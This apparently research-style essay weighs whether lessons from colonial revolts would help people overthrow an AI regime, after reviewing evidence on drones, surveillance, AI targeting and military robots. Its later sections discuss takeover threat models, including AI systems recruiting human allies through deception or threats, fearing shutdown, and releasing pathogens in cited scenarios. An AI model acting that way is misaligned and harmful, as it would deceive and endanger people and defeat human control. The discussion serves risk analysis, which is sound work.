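Portugal was a dictatorship, so the public could not vote against its colonial wars, but the army could refuse to continue them. Mack finished most of his article before April 1974, while Portugal was still fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. He noted that younger officials wanted closer ties with Western Europe, that the army depended on weapons from its NATO allies, and that thousands of people had shown their opposition by emigrating. That April, junior officers tired of 13 years of war overthrew the government, and its successors soon gave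 up the colonies. Between 8,000 and 9,000 Portuguese soldiers had died. Relative to population, that was about the same yearly death rate as France's in Algeria.

The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 after losing about 15,000 soldiers in nine years. Relative to population, its yearly losses were about a sixth of America's in Vietnam, and censorship hid them from the public for most of the war. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and more money for reform at home, and his generals had no convincing plan for winning.

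### Costs other than deaths

Deaths, financial costs, conscription, moral revulsion and no prospect of winning usually occur together, but in a few wars their effects can be separated.

- **Money.** The Netherlands gave up Indonesia in 1949 after the United States threatened to cut off its Marshall Plan aid, which the Dutch needed to rebuild after the Second World War. Mack considers this threat the critical factor. It was a cost that an ally imposed, and the insurgents could not have imposed it by killing soldiers.
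- **Conscription.** France sent conscripts to Algeria but not to Indochina, and it left both. A draft can therefore strengthen opposition, as it did in the United States, but an occupier may give up without one.
- **Moral revulsion.** Merom finds that moral objections dominated the French campaign against the Algerian War, partly because conscripts and reservists saw the brutality and could not stomach it. Mack thinks most French people minded the cost to France more than the cost to Algerians. Both could be right, since the most active opponents of a war are often not typical of the public.
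- **No prospect of winning.** Only about 3 percent of France's forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu, by Mack's estimate, so France could have replaced the men. The defeat ended the war mainly because few people still believed that replacing them would lead to victory.

The United States was also losing no soldiers in combat in Afghanistan when President Joe Biden decided to leave. No American died in combat there between the agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 and August 2021, when a bomb killed 13 American troops during the evacuation of Kabul. Biden argued that the Taliban would resume attacks on Americans if American troops stayed, and that more years of fighting would not change the result. So the threat of deaths still mattered, because there seemed to be nothing to gain by accepting them.

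### When machines replace soldiers

An occupier that fights with machines avoids most deaths among its own troops and may not need a draft. In the earlier example, voters who saw a 10 percent chance of victory would accept at most 1,000 more deaths. If they expected no more deaths, they might let the war continue for even a 1 percent chance, as long as they did not mind the expense or the harm to others. Machines could let an occupier stay long after most people had stopped believing it could win.

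Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He treats war as a destructive way for each side to find out how strong the other is and how much it is willing to suffer. A state that risks only machines shows its strength but little about its willingness to suffer, so a determined opponent has reason to hold out. Governments can also start such wars without first building much political support. Gartzke therefore expects automation to make wars more frequent but less decisive.

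Gartzke also expects the use of machines to make wars more dangerous for civilians. Insurgents achieve little by destroying a machine that the occupier can replace, so those who refuse to give up will look for people to attack, such as the occupier's leaders, suppliers and allies, and eventually its population. Gartzke points to Somalia, where the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 persuaded President Bill Clinton to withdraw. An occupier that sends machines instead of soldiers may be unusually sensitive to casualties, or may not care much about the war. If it doesn't care much, losing enough expensive machines might make it leave.

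Automation might also prevent some wars. If both sides can see that the machines will win, the weaker one may settle or submit without fighting. Counts of insurgencies would not include these cases, and for a colonized people this kind of peace could mean permanent subjection.

Gartzke's argument is theoretical, and I am least convinced by the idea that attacks on civilians would make an occupier leave. Mack's theory depends on the occupier's people feeling safe at home. If insurgents kill them there, the war is no longer remote, and people may accept far higher losses to win it. The United States responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 by invading Afghanistan, and it stayed for twenty years. Spain, the case usually cited on the other side, withdrew from Iraq soon after bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people in March 2004, but the party that won the election three days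 later had promised to withdraw before the bombings.

Voters may also be more willing to go to war when they bear less of the burden. Caverley, in *Democratic Militarism*, notes that democracies took part in fewer than 15 percent of new military interventions between 1960 and 1989 but in 30 of 69, or 43 percent, between 2000 and 2009. Part of the increase must reflect the growing number of democracies. Caverley's explanation is that when an army relies on expensive equipment instead of large numbers of soldiers, ordinary voters risk less and wealthier taxpayers cover more of the bill.

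Survey experiments give some support to the idea that lower risk to soldiers makes force more acceptable. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke described hypothetical military operations to Americans, who were more willing to support force when it involved drones. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, if this would protect American troops. They also became more willing to develop such weapons if other countries were doing so.

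Without such a reason, most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. In an Ipsos poll of adults in 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21, 61 percent opposed their use and 21 percent supported it. Drones under human control have been more popular. In a 2015 Pew Research Center poll, 58 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, though nearly half were very concerned that the strikes endangered civilians.

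These surveys predate the widespread use of AI chatbots, so attitudes to military AI may have changed. Their questions were also about weapons or single operations, not a ten-year occupation. Support for an occupation might fall as spending and reports of civilian deaths mounted. But the number of the occupier's own dead would not rise, and Mueller thinks those are the only deaths that have moved American opinion much in past wars.

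## What drones, surveillance and robots have done to insurgencies so far

Since the early 2000s, several armies have fought insurgents with drones, phone surveillance and, more recently, AI that suggests targets. No army has yet occupied a country with machines alone, so these wars are the closest evidence of what happens when a force risks few soldiers and can see much more. People directed all of these forces, decided whom to attack and when to stop, and bore the political consequences.

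The technology has had three main effects, which have not all helped the same side.

| Effect | Who has gained so far | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths among the occupier's soldiers | The occupier, which can fight for longer | Good that machines spare soldiers, weak on whether this changes who wins |
| Better identification of insurgents | The occupier, where it had local help and could act quickly | Fairly good for violence over weeks or months, weak for the outcomes of wars |
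| Cheap weapons | Often insurgents at first, then both sides | Mostly news reports and the fighters' own claims |

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Between 2004 and 2015 the United States carried out about 400 drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas, a mountainous region of more than three million people on the Afghan border. The main targets were al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban, who wanted to overthrow Pakistan's government, and the Haqqani network, which also fought in Afghanistan. The United States had no open military presence on the ground and did not try to govern the region. The campaign is therefore evidence of what drones can do to armed groups, but not of whether they help an occupier rule.

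Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared weeks with and without strikes in the region's seven districts from 2007 to 2011. The timing of strikes from week to week depended partly on chance, because clouds, demand for drones elsewhere and officials' work schedules could delay them. A simple comparison over the years would mislead, since the United States stepped up its strikes after violence had already risen.

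Johnston and Sarbahi estimate that a district had 0.68 militant attacks in a week with a drone strike, about a quarter fewer than the weekly average of 0.88. Attacks did not increase in neighbouring areas, so the militants do not seem to have simply moved. But the study found no clear effect beyond the week of the strike, and it counted attacks on civilians, not on soldiers. The same fall would appear if militants merely postponed some attacks until the following week.

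*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) looked at the whole programme month by month and found a larger and longer-lasting effect. In the year before it began, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month.

The strikes did too little damage to explain a fall of this size. Mir and Moore attribute much of the fall to fear, which suggests that surveillance can weaken an organization even without a strike. Militants moved and communicated less because they thought a drone might find them, and they began to suspect one another of spying. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir adds that surviving members described desertions and a shortage of men. Both groups Mir studied, al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban, also struggled to absorb new recruits,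 any of whom might have been an informer.

Killing leaders may have been less useful than frightening their followers. The political scientist Anouk Rigterink compared strikes that killed a leader with strikes that missed one, since luck often decided whether the leader died. According to Political Science Now's *drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*, 137 of about 379 strikes on identifiable groups targeted an individual leader. In three of the six months after a hit, groups carried out 48 to 70 percent more attacks than after a miss. Rigterink thinks this happened because new leaders had trouble controlling their men.

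Rigterink's finding is consistent with Mir and Moore's. Militants had reason to fear drones whether a strike hit or missed, so comparing hits with misses leaves out most of the effect of fear and measures the effect of losing a leader. The finding is harder to reconcile with Johnston and Sarbahi, who found fewer attacks in weeks when a strike killed a leader, although trouble over the succession may take longer than a week to show.

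Critics have long argued that the strikes create new militants by killing civilians. Johnston and Sarbahi had no data on recruitment. Aqil Shah, another political scientist, interviewed people in Pakistan and found no significant effect on recruitment (cited in a review by Butt, 2019), and Mir came to a similar conclusion. But interviews can easily miss people who joined and died. Drones fly less in gusty weather, so economists used wind as a source of chance variation and found that strikes led to more attacks over the following days and weeks. Most published studies suggest that the campaign reduced violence locally while it lasted, but the question isn't settled.

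The campaign also depended on local help, because drones reduced the need for American soldiers much more than the need for collaborators. Mir argues that drones work against insurgents only if the force using them knows the local population well and can act on leads quickly. In Pakistan, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had extensive covert help from Pakistani intelligence and flew from nearby bases. In Yemen, at least until 2013, the United States lacked steady surveillance and a capable local partner, and it struggled to find its targets.

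Reliance on informers also endangered some of the people who supported the drone campaign. In December 2009 a Jordanian doctor whom the CIA believed to be its agent inside al-Qaeda blew himself up in Khost, Afghanistan, at an American base that supported the campaign, killing seven Americans who worked for the agency.

### Why the Taliban still won

The Afghan Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, although the United States had hunted them with drones for almost twenty years. In May 2016 a drone strike killed their leader, Akhtar Mansour, and the Taliban named a successor within days. American aircraft dropped more than 7,400 bombs and missiles on Afghanistan in 2019, the most in at least a decade.

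The best explanation for the difference between Pakistan and Afghanistan is that Pakistan had a large army, which moved into the tribal areas and held them after drone strikes had weakened the militants. Drones can make an area dangerous for insurgents, but someone else has to hold and govern it, which Afghanistan's government could not do. Before that government fell, Mir warned that it would struggle to control territory even if the United States badly damaged its enemies.

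The Taliban also had deeper local roots than al-Qaeda, whose members in Pakistan were mostly foreigners and probably numbered in the low hundreds. A movement with tens of thousands of fighters and its own courts and tax collectors can lose many leaders without collapsing.

Air strikes may have increased insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Lyall found that insurgents attacked the American-led coalition's forces more often after its air strikes, although his work on Chechnya had found that shelling reduced attacks. Johnston and Sarbahi point out that the Afghanistan result covers all air strikes, not just drone strikes. When Lyall looked at drones alone, the increase was statistically insignificant in five of six models.

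A successful local campaign may reveal little about how a war will end. The Haqqani network was one of the three main targets in Pakistan, and Americans killed several of its commanders. But in September 2021 its leader, Sirajuddin Haqqani, became Afghanistan's interior minister. The Pakistani Taliban also recovered, helped by a sanctuary in Afghanistan, which their allies now ruled.

Low American casualties probably made the war in Afghanistan easier to sustain, but Biden still ended it. The drone campaigns are therefore good evidence that an occupier can keep fighting while losing few soldiers, but not that it will win by doing so.

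### Phone coverage and violence in Iraq

Mobile phones can make informing on insurgents safer, because villagers can call a tip line from home without meeting a soldier. Phones also let an army intercept calls and track people. But they help insurgents coordinate attacks too, so it was unclear which side would gain as coverage spread.

*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) answered this for Iraq using the locations of about 2,400 phone towers and nearly 169,000 attacks between 2004 and 2009. It compared towers that brought coverage to new areas with towers that mainly added capacity where phones already worked. If companies had simply built towers where they correctly predicted that violence would decline, attacks should have fallen around both kinds.

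Attacks fell only around towers that added substantial new coverage. The drop over the next four months was about 40 percent of the average level of violence in those areas. It extended a few kilometres beyond the edge of the coverage, so insurgents had not just moved their attacks nearby. The effect was smaller across whole districts. In one version of the analysis, adding about two towers to a district reduced attacks by roughly 10 percent in the following month, a result that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. That effect faded after about two months.

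Shapiro and Weidmann think tips from civilians explain most of the decline. Intercepted calls tend to lead to senior insurgents who work across a wide area, so intercepts should reduce violence throughout a district, without a larger effect near the new tower. Tips from neighbours should reduce violence both near the tower and across the district. The fall was also largest in Sunni areas, where the insurgents were strongest and informing had been most dangerous. This evidence is indirect because the military kept its records of tips and intercepts secret.

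The insurgents in Iraq do not seem to have expected this, since they threatened phone companies for being slow to put up masts. The Taliban, by contrast, forced companies in Afghanistan to switch off their towers at night. Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security* explains the difference by the competing effects of phones, which help insurgents organize but also help civilians inform on them.

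Which effect is larger also depends on the government. A study of Africa found that new phone coverage slightly raised the chance of a recorded armed clash in the following year. Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that many African governments could not act on tips, though they also note that people in places with phones are more likely to report violence. In Iraq, phones helped the Americans because many civilians already wanted to inform and soldiers could respond. A phone network would be less dangerous to a movement that most people supported, unless the occupier could learn what it needed by listening in.

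### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Gaza was one of the most closely watched places in the world before October 2023. Israel monitored its phones, flew drones over it and had built a border fence with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns. On 7 October the Palestinian group Hamas broke through the fence and led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier, but officers thought Hamas could not carry it out.

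In the war that followed, the Israeli military used AI on a scale no army had publicly acknowledged before. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it could produce 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had once produced about 50 a year.

A second system, Lavender, reportedly scored individuals on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an April 2024 report on the system. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, that a sample check had found it wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database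 that helped analysts cross-check information.

If the 10 percent figure was right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. But the system's mistakes were probably not the main reason so many civilians died. The officers also said that commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior fighter, often while he was at home with his family. Better identification makes violence more selective only if commanders also choose to limit the harm to people near the target.

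Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and thousands of its fighters, and broke up much of its organized army, but did not destroy the group. In January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost. Its gunmen were back on the streets within days of the ceasefire that began in October 2025, and it was still the strongest Palestinian force in Gaza. By then the war had killed more than 67,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not count fighters and civilians separately.

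Surveillance also often failed to find the people Israel most wanted to find. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, survived for a year until an infantry patrol killed him in October 2024 without knowing who he was. Soldiers rescued eight of the 251 hostages taken on 7 October, and negotiated deals freed most of the others who survived.

It is unclear whether AI made Israel's campaign more or less effective, because nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of the targeting systems from that of conventional bombing, tanks and tens of thousands of soldiers. If Israel had not used those systems, Hamas might have kept more of its commanders. But finding targets much faster did not produce a rival government that could replace Hamas. The United States had also lacked a government that could replace the insurgents in most of rural Afghanistan.

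### Insurgents with drones in Myanmar and the Sahel

Armed drones once belonged almost entirely to states, but insurgents can now adapt civilian models. An Institute for Security Studies analysis on allAfrica (2026) puts the price of a Chinese-made Mavic, a common model, at under $5,000. Many armed groups that could never buy an aircraft can afford that.

Myanmar's rebels, who are fighting the military rulers who seized power in their country in 2021, were among the first insurgents to benefit from drones on a large scale. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used large numbers of modified drones in an offensive that captured dozens of towns and army posts in the north. In August 2024 the alliance took a regional military headquarters. The army then built up its own drone units, largely with Chinese equipment, and won back several towns in 2025. Conscription and Chinese pressure on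 the rebels also helped the army, and drones were not the only reason for either side's gains.

By late 2026 both sides were using them heavily:

- In September the main pro-democracy resistance group said its drones had attacked an air base beside Mandalay's international airport. The attack forced the airport to close, as Rising (2026) reports in *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base*.
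- The army has used large drones to carry food and ammunition to troops trapped in a besieged base. Local military sources told Burma News International, in *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*, that the Arakan Army, one of the ethnic forces, had brought some of them down.
- In November resistance officials said the army had turned to attack drones near the Thai border after heavy infantry losses and complaints from Thailand about stray shells, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026).

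The army's reported reasons in November are a small example of drones replacing soldiers because too many had died. The drones did not end the war. *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the resistance holds over a third of the country, but the article is unsigned and such estimates vary widely.

In Mali, by contrast, the government had the early advantage. In November 2023 its army and Russian mercenaries, supported by Turkish-made drones, captured Kidal, a northern town that rebels had controlled for about a decade. In April 2026 separatists and JNIM, a group linked to al-Qaeda, jointly attacked the army and its Russian allies, and the separatists said they had retaken Kidal. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes videos from the offensive in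 which small drones dive at a Russian vehicle and hit three men, labelled in the videos as Russian, at an airfield.

The Russian force, now called Africa Corps, responded with more air strikes and a new type of attack drone, according to The Straits Times' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (2026). Mali's army killed a senior JNIM figure with a drone in June, according to Hessoun's *Du MUJAO au JNIM* (2026). But in September JNIM used its own drones to hit a drone base in the town of Sévaré, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Later that month it ambushed a convoy, starting with drones, and killed at least four Russians, according to Noude's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

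Allen concludes in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that accessible drones have given non-state groups an advantage. That is plausible for Mali, where insurgents can now hit aircraft and bases that used to be largely out of their reach. But insurgents' footage shows the attacks that succeed, not the ones that miss, so it may make drones look more effective than they are. The April offensive also brought together two groups that had often fought each other, so its results may not be due to drones alone. Nobody has yet studied statistically how insurgents' drones affect violence, as Johnston and Sarbahi did for American drone strikes in Pakistan. The war in Myanmar suggests that a richer opponent can copy the weapon within a year or two, so the insurgents' advantage may be temporary.

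### Ground robots in Ukraine

The largest fleets of ground robots are in Ukraine. The war there is between two regular armies, not an insurgency, but it is the best available guide to what such robots can do in 2026.

Ukraine uses ground robots mostly for supply and evacuation. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, with a total of about 112,000 by early September. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one experienced brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks involved supplies or evacuation and only 2 percent involved combat.

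These missions save lives, though nobody knows how many. If one trip in a hundred would have killed or wounded a soldier, the robots would have prevented about 1,100 casualties in eight months. The true figure could be lower if units send robots on trips they would never have ordered soldiers to make. Bidochko describes one rescue that an army would hardly have attempted seven times with human teams. A soldier was trapped near Russian lines for 33 days, and Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him before a seventh brought him back alive.

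Armed robots are still much less reliable. In July 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone landed a robot with a machine gun on a Russian-held shore, where it fired on targets. In the autumn Ukraine sent 28 armed robots to attack Russian positions without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack may get through.

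Robots therefore keep soldiers out of danger only if an army can replace lost robots fast enough. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in the first eleven months of 2026, and that the losses have forced Russia to put troops and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. The larger figure may include robots that Russia could repair. Both figures come from Russia's enemy, but even by the lower count, a cheap drone can often stop a ground robot.

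The robots also need many people. Operators steer most of the robots from a distance, drone pilots watch the route, soldiers load and unload them, and mechanics repair the ones that return. Many of these people work further from the front than the soldiers the robots replace, but they still have to be recruited, trained and paid, and they can refuse to serve. The robots have done very little of what an occupier's soldiers do after the fighting, such as searching houses, guarding officials or deciding which of two neighbours is telling the truth.

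## Which conditions of guerrilla success would hold against AI forces

The robots in Ukraine still depend on many people, but AI forces able to hold a whole country would depend on far fewer. Fever and the occupier's fear of casualties would probably help insurgents much less than they helped earlier guerrillas. Insurgents might still be able to cut off the AI forces' supplies and, for a while, refuse to do work those forces needed. The biggest difference may be that an AI system that had seized power for itself might have nowhere to retreat to, whereas colonial powers could lose a war and go home.

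### The argument from colonial revolts

The hopeful argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Since 1800, many colonized peoples have driven out rulers who were richer and better armed.
2. They could do so because certain conditions held. The ruler needed local labour, for example, or could leave without risking its own survival.
3. Enough of these conditions could hold again under AI rule.
4. A loss of power to AI therefore need not be permanent.

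The first two premises are fairly safe, although scholars disagree about which conditions mattered most. The argument could fail at the third. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, since even a 1 percent chance of recovery would make it true.

How bad a takeover would be depends partly on whether people could recover from it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophes that humanity can eventually recover from, such as the Black Death, and existential ones, which it can't. They count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential.

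The odds of ever overthrowing an AI regime depend heavily on whether the chance of success grows or shrinks with time. Suppose the regime faces a 1 percent risk of overthrow each year. If that risk stays the same, the regime has a 63 percent chance of falling within a century. If the risk halves every ten years because the regime keeps getting stronger, the chance that it ever falls is only about 18 percent. Colonized peoples' chances grew, with their success rate more than tripling after the First World War. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives a reason to expect the opposite with AI. It compares power-seeking AI systems to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory and gets harder to contain as it spreads.

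Writers also disagree about how one-sided the contest would be. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, discussing a war with AI in BBC Science Focus, asked whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic, arguing in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, leaving nobody to revolt.

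A reader of The Argument, an online magazine, objected to comparisons of this kind in a comment. The reader argued that we are far more intelligent than the mosquito that carries malaria and would gladly get rid of it, but are nowhere close to doing so. The example shows that a much weaker opponent can survive, but insurgents also have to make the ruler give something up.

If Kokotajlo is right that a modest advantage over a disunited opponent could be enough for a takeover, colonial history becomes more relevant to what happens afterwards, because people might later overthrow a ruler with only a modest advantage. It would be much less relevant if AI could take over only with an overwhelming advantage.

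In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives a different reason for hope: AI systems may not seek lasting power over humanity. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To justify fears of a permanent takeover, the argument has to show that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity for good, and he finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

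Some of his evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused. A model's chat answers are a poor guide to what a more capable one would do with an army. But his point about degree matters for revolts, because an AI system that valued power without insisting on total control might offer concessions. Many insurgencies end in draws through such concessions.

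Writers on AI risk have mostly discussed numbers, labour, human allies and safe bases. The comparisons with settler states, mechanized armies and fever-stricken expeditions are inferences from historical studies of human armies. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, warns that AI may think about war very differently from humans, so any of these inferences could be wrong.

### Casualties, conscience and a home to withdraw to

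Robots have no families to mourn them or vote against the war, so an AI ruler that lost a thousand robots would lose only the cost of replacing them. Insurgents would therefore have to make the losses expensive.

Making an occupation expensive might still work against AI forces, because expense has helped drive out occupiers before. It was one reason Britain left Saint-Domingue in 1798, along with disease and Louverture's resistance. Human governments often fight on to avoid looking weak or to justify the lives already lost. An AI system without pride might leave sooner, once the territory cost more than it yielded.

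But an AI system could withdraw only if it had somewhere else to go. One whose servers, factories and power stations were all in the country it ruled would resemble a home government or a settler state more than an expeditionary army. Since the First World War, rebels have won outright in 27 percent of wars against home governments and 57 percent of wars against occupiers. Mack thought that settlers ruling alone would be harder to defeat than the country they came from. An AI system would be in a more desperate position than settlers, because those in Algeria could sail to France, while people who defeated an AI ruler would probably delete it. Kokotajlo recounts that Cortés destroyed his ships in 1519 so that his men could not retreat, and an AI system with no other base would be unable to retreat from the start.

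The 27 percent figure is therefore a better starting point than the 57 percent one, but it may still be too high, because many of the rebels it includes had foreign patrons, refuge across a border or defectors from the government's army.

The best reply is that software can move more easily than settlers. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes AI systems that house a huge population of copies in a small space, split among several headquarters. Such a system could give up one country, as France gave up Algeria. Revolts would then have the best chance in the places it valued least, such as mountains without mines or power stations. The people there would be free, but the AI system next to them would still be growing.

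Both sides would also find it hard to trust a settlement. Gartzke describes a common cause of war in which a rising power accepts terms now and demands better ones once it is stronger, so its opponent prefers to fight at once. People would have reason to fear this from an AI system that withdrew to its data centres, and the system would have reason to fear that people would switch it off when they could. Without a way to make promises binding, each might fight on when a human occupier would have signed a treaty and left.

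AI forces could retain some moral restraint. Thorstad cites research suggesting that language models understand morality consistently well. One kind of dangerous AI he describes gives human disempowerment some moral weight, though much less than it should. Such an AI might take power and still stop short of massacre.

The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026) suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse. Moral objections helped end the wars in Algeria and Vietnam through their influence on voters, conscripts and officials, but an AI system acting for itself would not answer to any of these groups. The colonial record also gives little reason to expect much restraint, since even human governments targeted civilians in about three-quarters of their colonial wars.

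### Limited troop numbers

Colonial powers were usually short of soldiers. Karnofsky argues that AI systems might not be, even if each was no more capable than a person. He assumes that training such a system takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces.

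*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) estimates that an AI company could run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of its AI systems by 2030 if they used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does.

Copies of an AI can plan, translate and watch cameras, but they need machines to search a house or hold a road. In the Dupuy Institute's models, a force facing a popular nationalist movement may need about ten soldiers for each insurgent. If 1 percent of the world's 8 billion people took up arms, there would be 80 million insurgents, and matching that ratio would take 800 million robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 after production expands. At $18, running 800 million robots around the clock would cost about $126 trillion a year, roughly the output of the world economy.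 At $1, it would cost about $7 trillion.

An AI ruler might be short of troops at first and have plenty later. But the ten-to-one ratio of troops to insurgents comes from human armies, and a force that knew who the insurgents were could manage with far fewer troops.

### Whether AI forces would be better informed

Lyall and Wilson argue that vehicles hurt armies by cutting their contact with civilians. AI forces could have even less contact, because a ruler that watched through cameras and sent out machines from guarded depots might have nobody on the ground whom villagers knew or trusted. People could learn what the sensors miss, leave their phones at home and pass messages by hand. Yahya Sinwar evaded Israeli surveillance in Gaza for a year.

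The opposite argument is stronger, at least for AI much more capable than today's. Few American soldiers in Iraq spoke the language, and people in Mosul told them less as their tour neared its end. AI forces could patrol on foot in large numbers, speak every local language and record every conversation, and they would never have to rotate home. Such a force, though fully mechanized, could have more contact with civilians than nineteenth-century foraging armies did.

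An AI force might also need civilians less, if sensors could replace informers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that states may find it fairly cheap to identify dissenters, using secret police that are hard to bribe and always watching.

Even a surveillance system that made many mistakes could suppress a revolt. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 10,000 are insurgents, and the system flags 90 percent of the insurgents and 1 percent of everyone else. If the ruler arrests everyone flagged, it will catch 9,000 insurgents and about 100,000 innocent people, so more than nine in ten arrests will be mistakes. But joining the revolt would still raise a person's risk of arrest from 1 percent to 90 percent, so staying out would be much safer.

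The insurgents' best hope in this example is anger over the arrests, which would wrong 100,000 families. American bombing in Vietnam strengthened the insurgents, but the bombs hit villagers whether or not they had joined. Nobody has tested how people respond when most victims of the violence are not insurgents, but joining is still far more dangerous than staying out.

### Labour and collaborators

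Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Forethought argues that AI could end this dependence, and that strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, another forum post, makes a similar argument about democracies. Industrialization gave ordinary citizens unusual power by bringing workers together in cities and making states depend on their labour and taxes, and AI may take that power away.

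People could also lose this power without a takeover, through what Jan Kulveit and colleagues call "gradual disempowerment". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) summarizes this as humanity slowly losing control over systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. There might then be no invasion to resist and no obvious moment to begin an insurgency.

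In colonial terms, people would move from the position of Malaya's rubber workers towards that of the Herero, whose land many settlers valued more than their labour. Gartzke distinguishes between taking land or goods, which a conqueror can do without the owners' consent, and getting people to do something, which requires their compliance. An AI ruler that wanted only minerals, electricity and space would need little from the people living nearby, and it would gain more by removing them the harder they resisted.

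Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* debate whether an occupier with robots would still need people to accept its rule. One argues that it would, because no number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace everyone. The reply is that a ruler whose robots can hold the mines and build more robots no longer needs to be popular. A third commenter points out that the two sides agree about how occupation works and differ mainly over how willing rulers would be to kill.

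The colonial cases support the commenter's view of what insurgents can do to a ruler who needs them alive. They give much less reassurance that such a ruler would spare them, since Trotha in South West Africa and Leclerc in Saint-Domingue were both ready to kill people their colonies depended on.

People would have the most influence while AI systems still needed them. Karnofsky expects AI systems seeking power to recruit human allies, who could rent servers and buy property on the systems' behalf. The systems might win these allies by deception, threats or a promise of better treatment once AI was in charge. If enough people refused to help, the attempt to take power could fail at this stage. But colonial powers seldom ran out of recruits while people expected colonial rule to last, and an AI system that looked certain to win could probably find plenty.

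One of Critch and Tsimerman's stories illustrates how badly a revolt might go if people waited to rebel. Robots take over most jobs and gain legal rights, and humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Some hungry people rebel, and the robots quickly kill them. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. The revolt comes only after people have lost nearly all their economic and political power, so the story doesn't show that an earlier revolt would fail.

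### Power, chips and repair

Yellow fever killed most of the French army in Saint-Domingue, but machines do not catch diseases, so disease is more likely to hurt the human side. Karnofsky lists biological weapons among the weapons AI systems might develop. In another story by Critch and Tsimerman, a robotics company at war with governments makes a vaccine for its own staff, then releases pathogens that kill most of humanity.

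The closest equivalent to fever for machines would be a shortage of electricity, chips or spare parts, since robots wear out and need replacing. Suppose an AI ruler has a million robots, a fifth of them break down each year, and its factories make 200,000 replacements a year. If insurgents destroy 50,000 robots a year, the fleet shrinks towards 750,000. If they instead halve the factories' output, it shrinks towards 500,000. If they stop production completely, about a third of the robots are left after five years.

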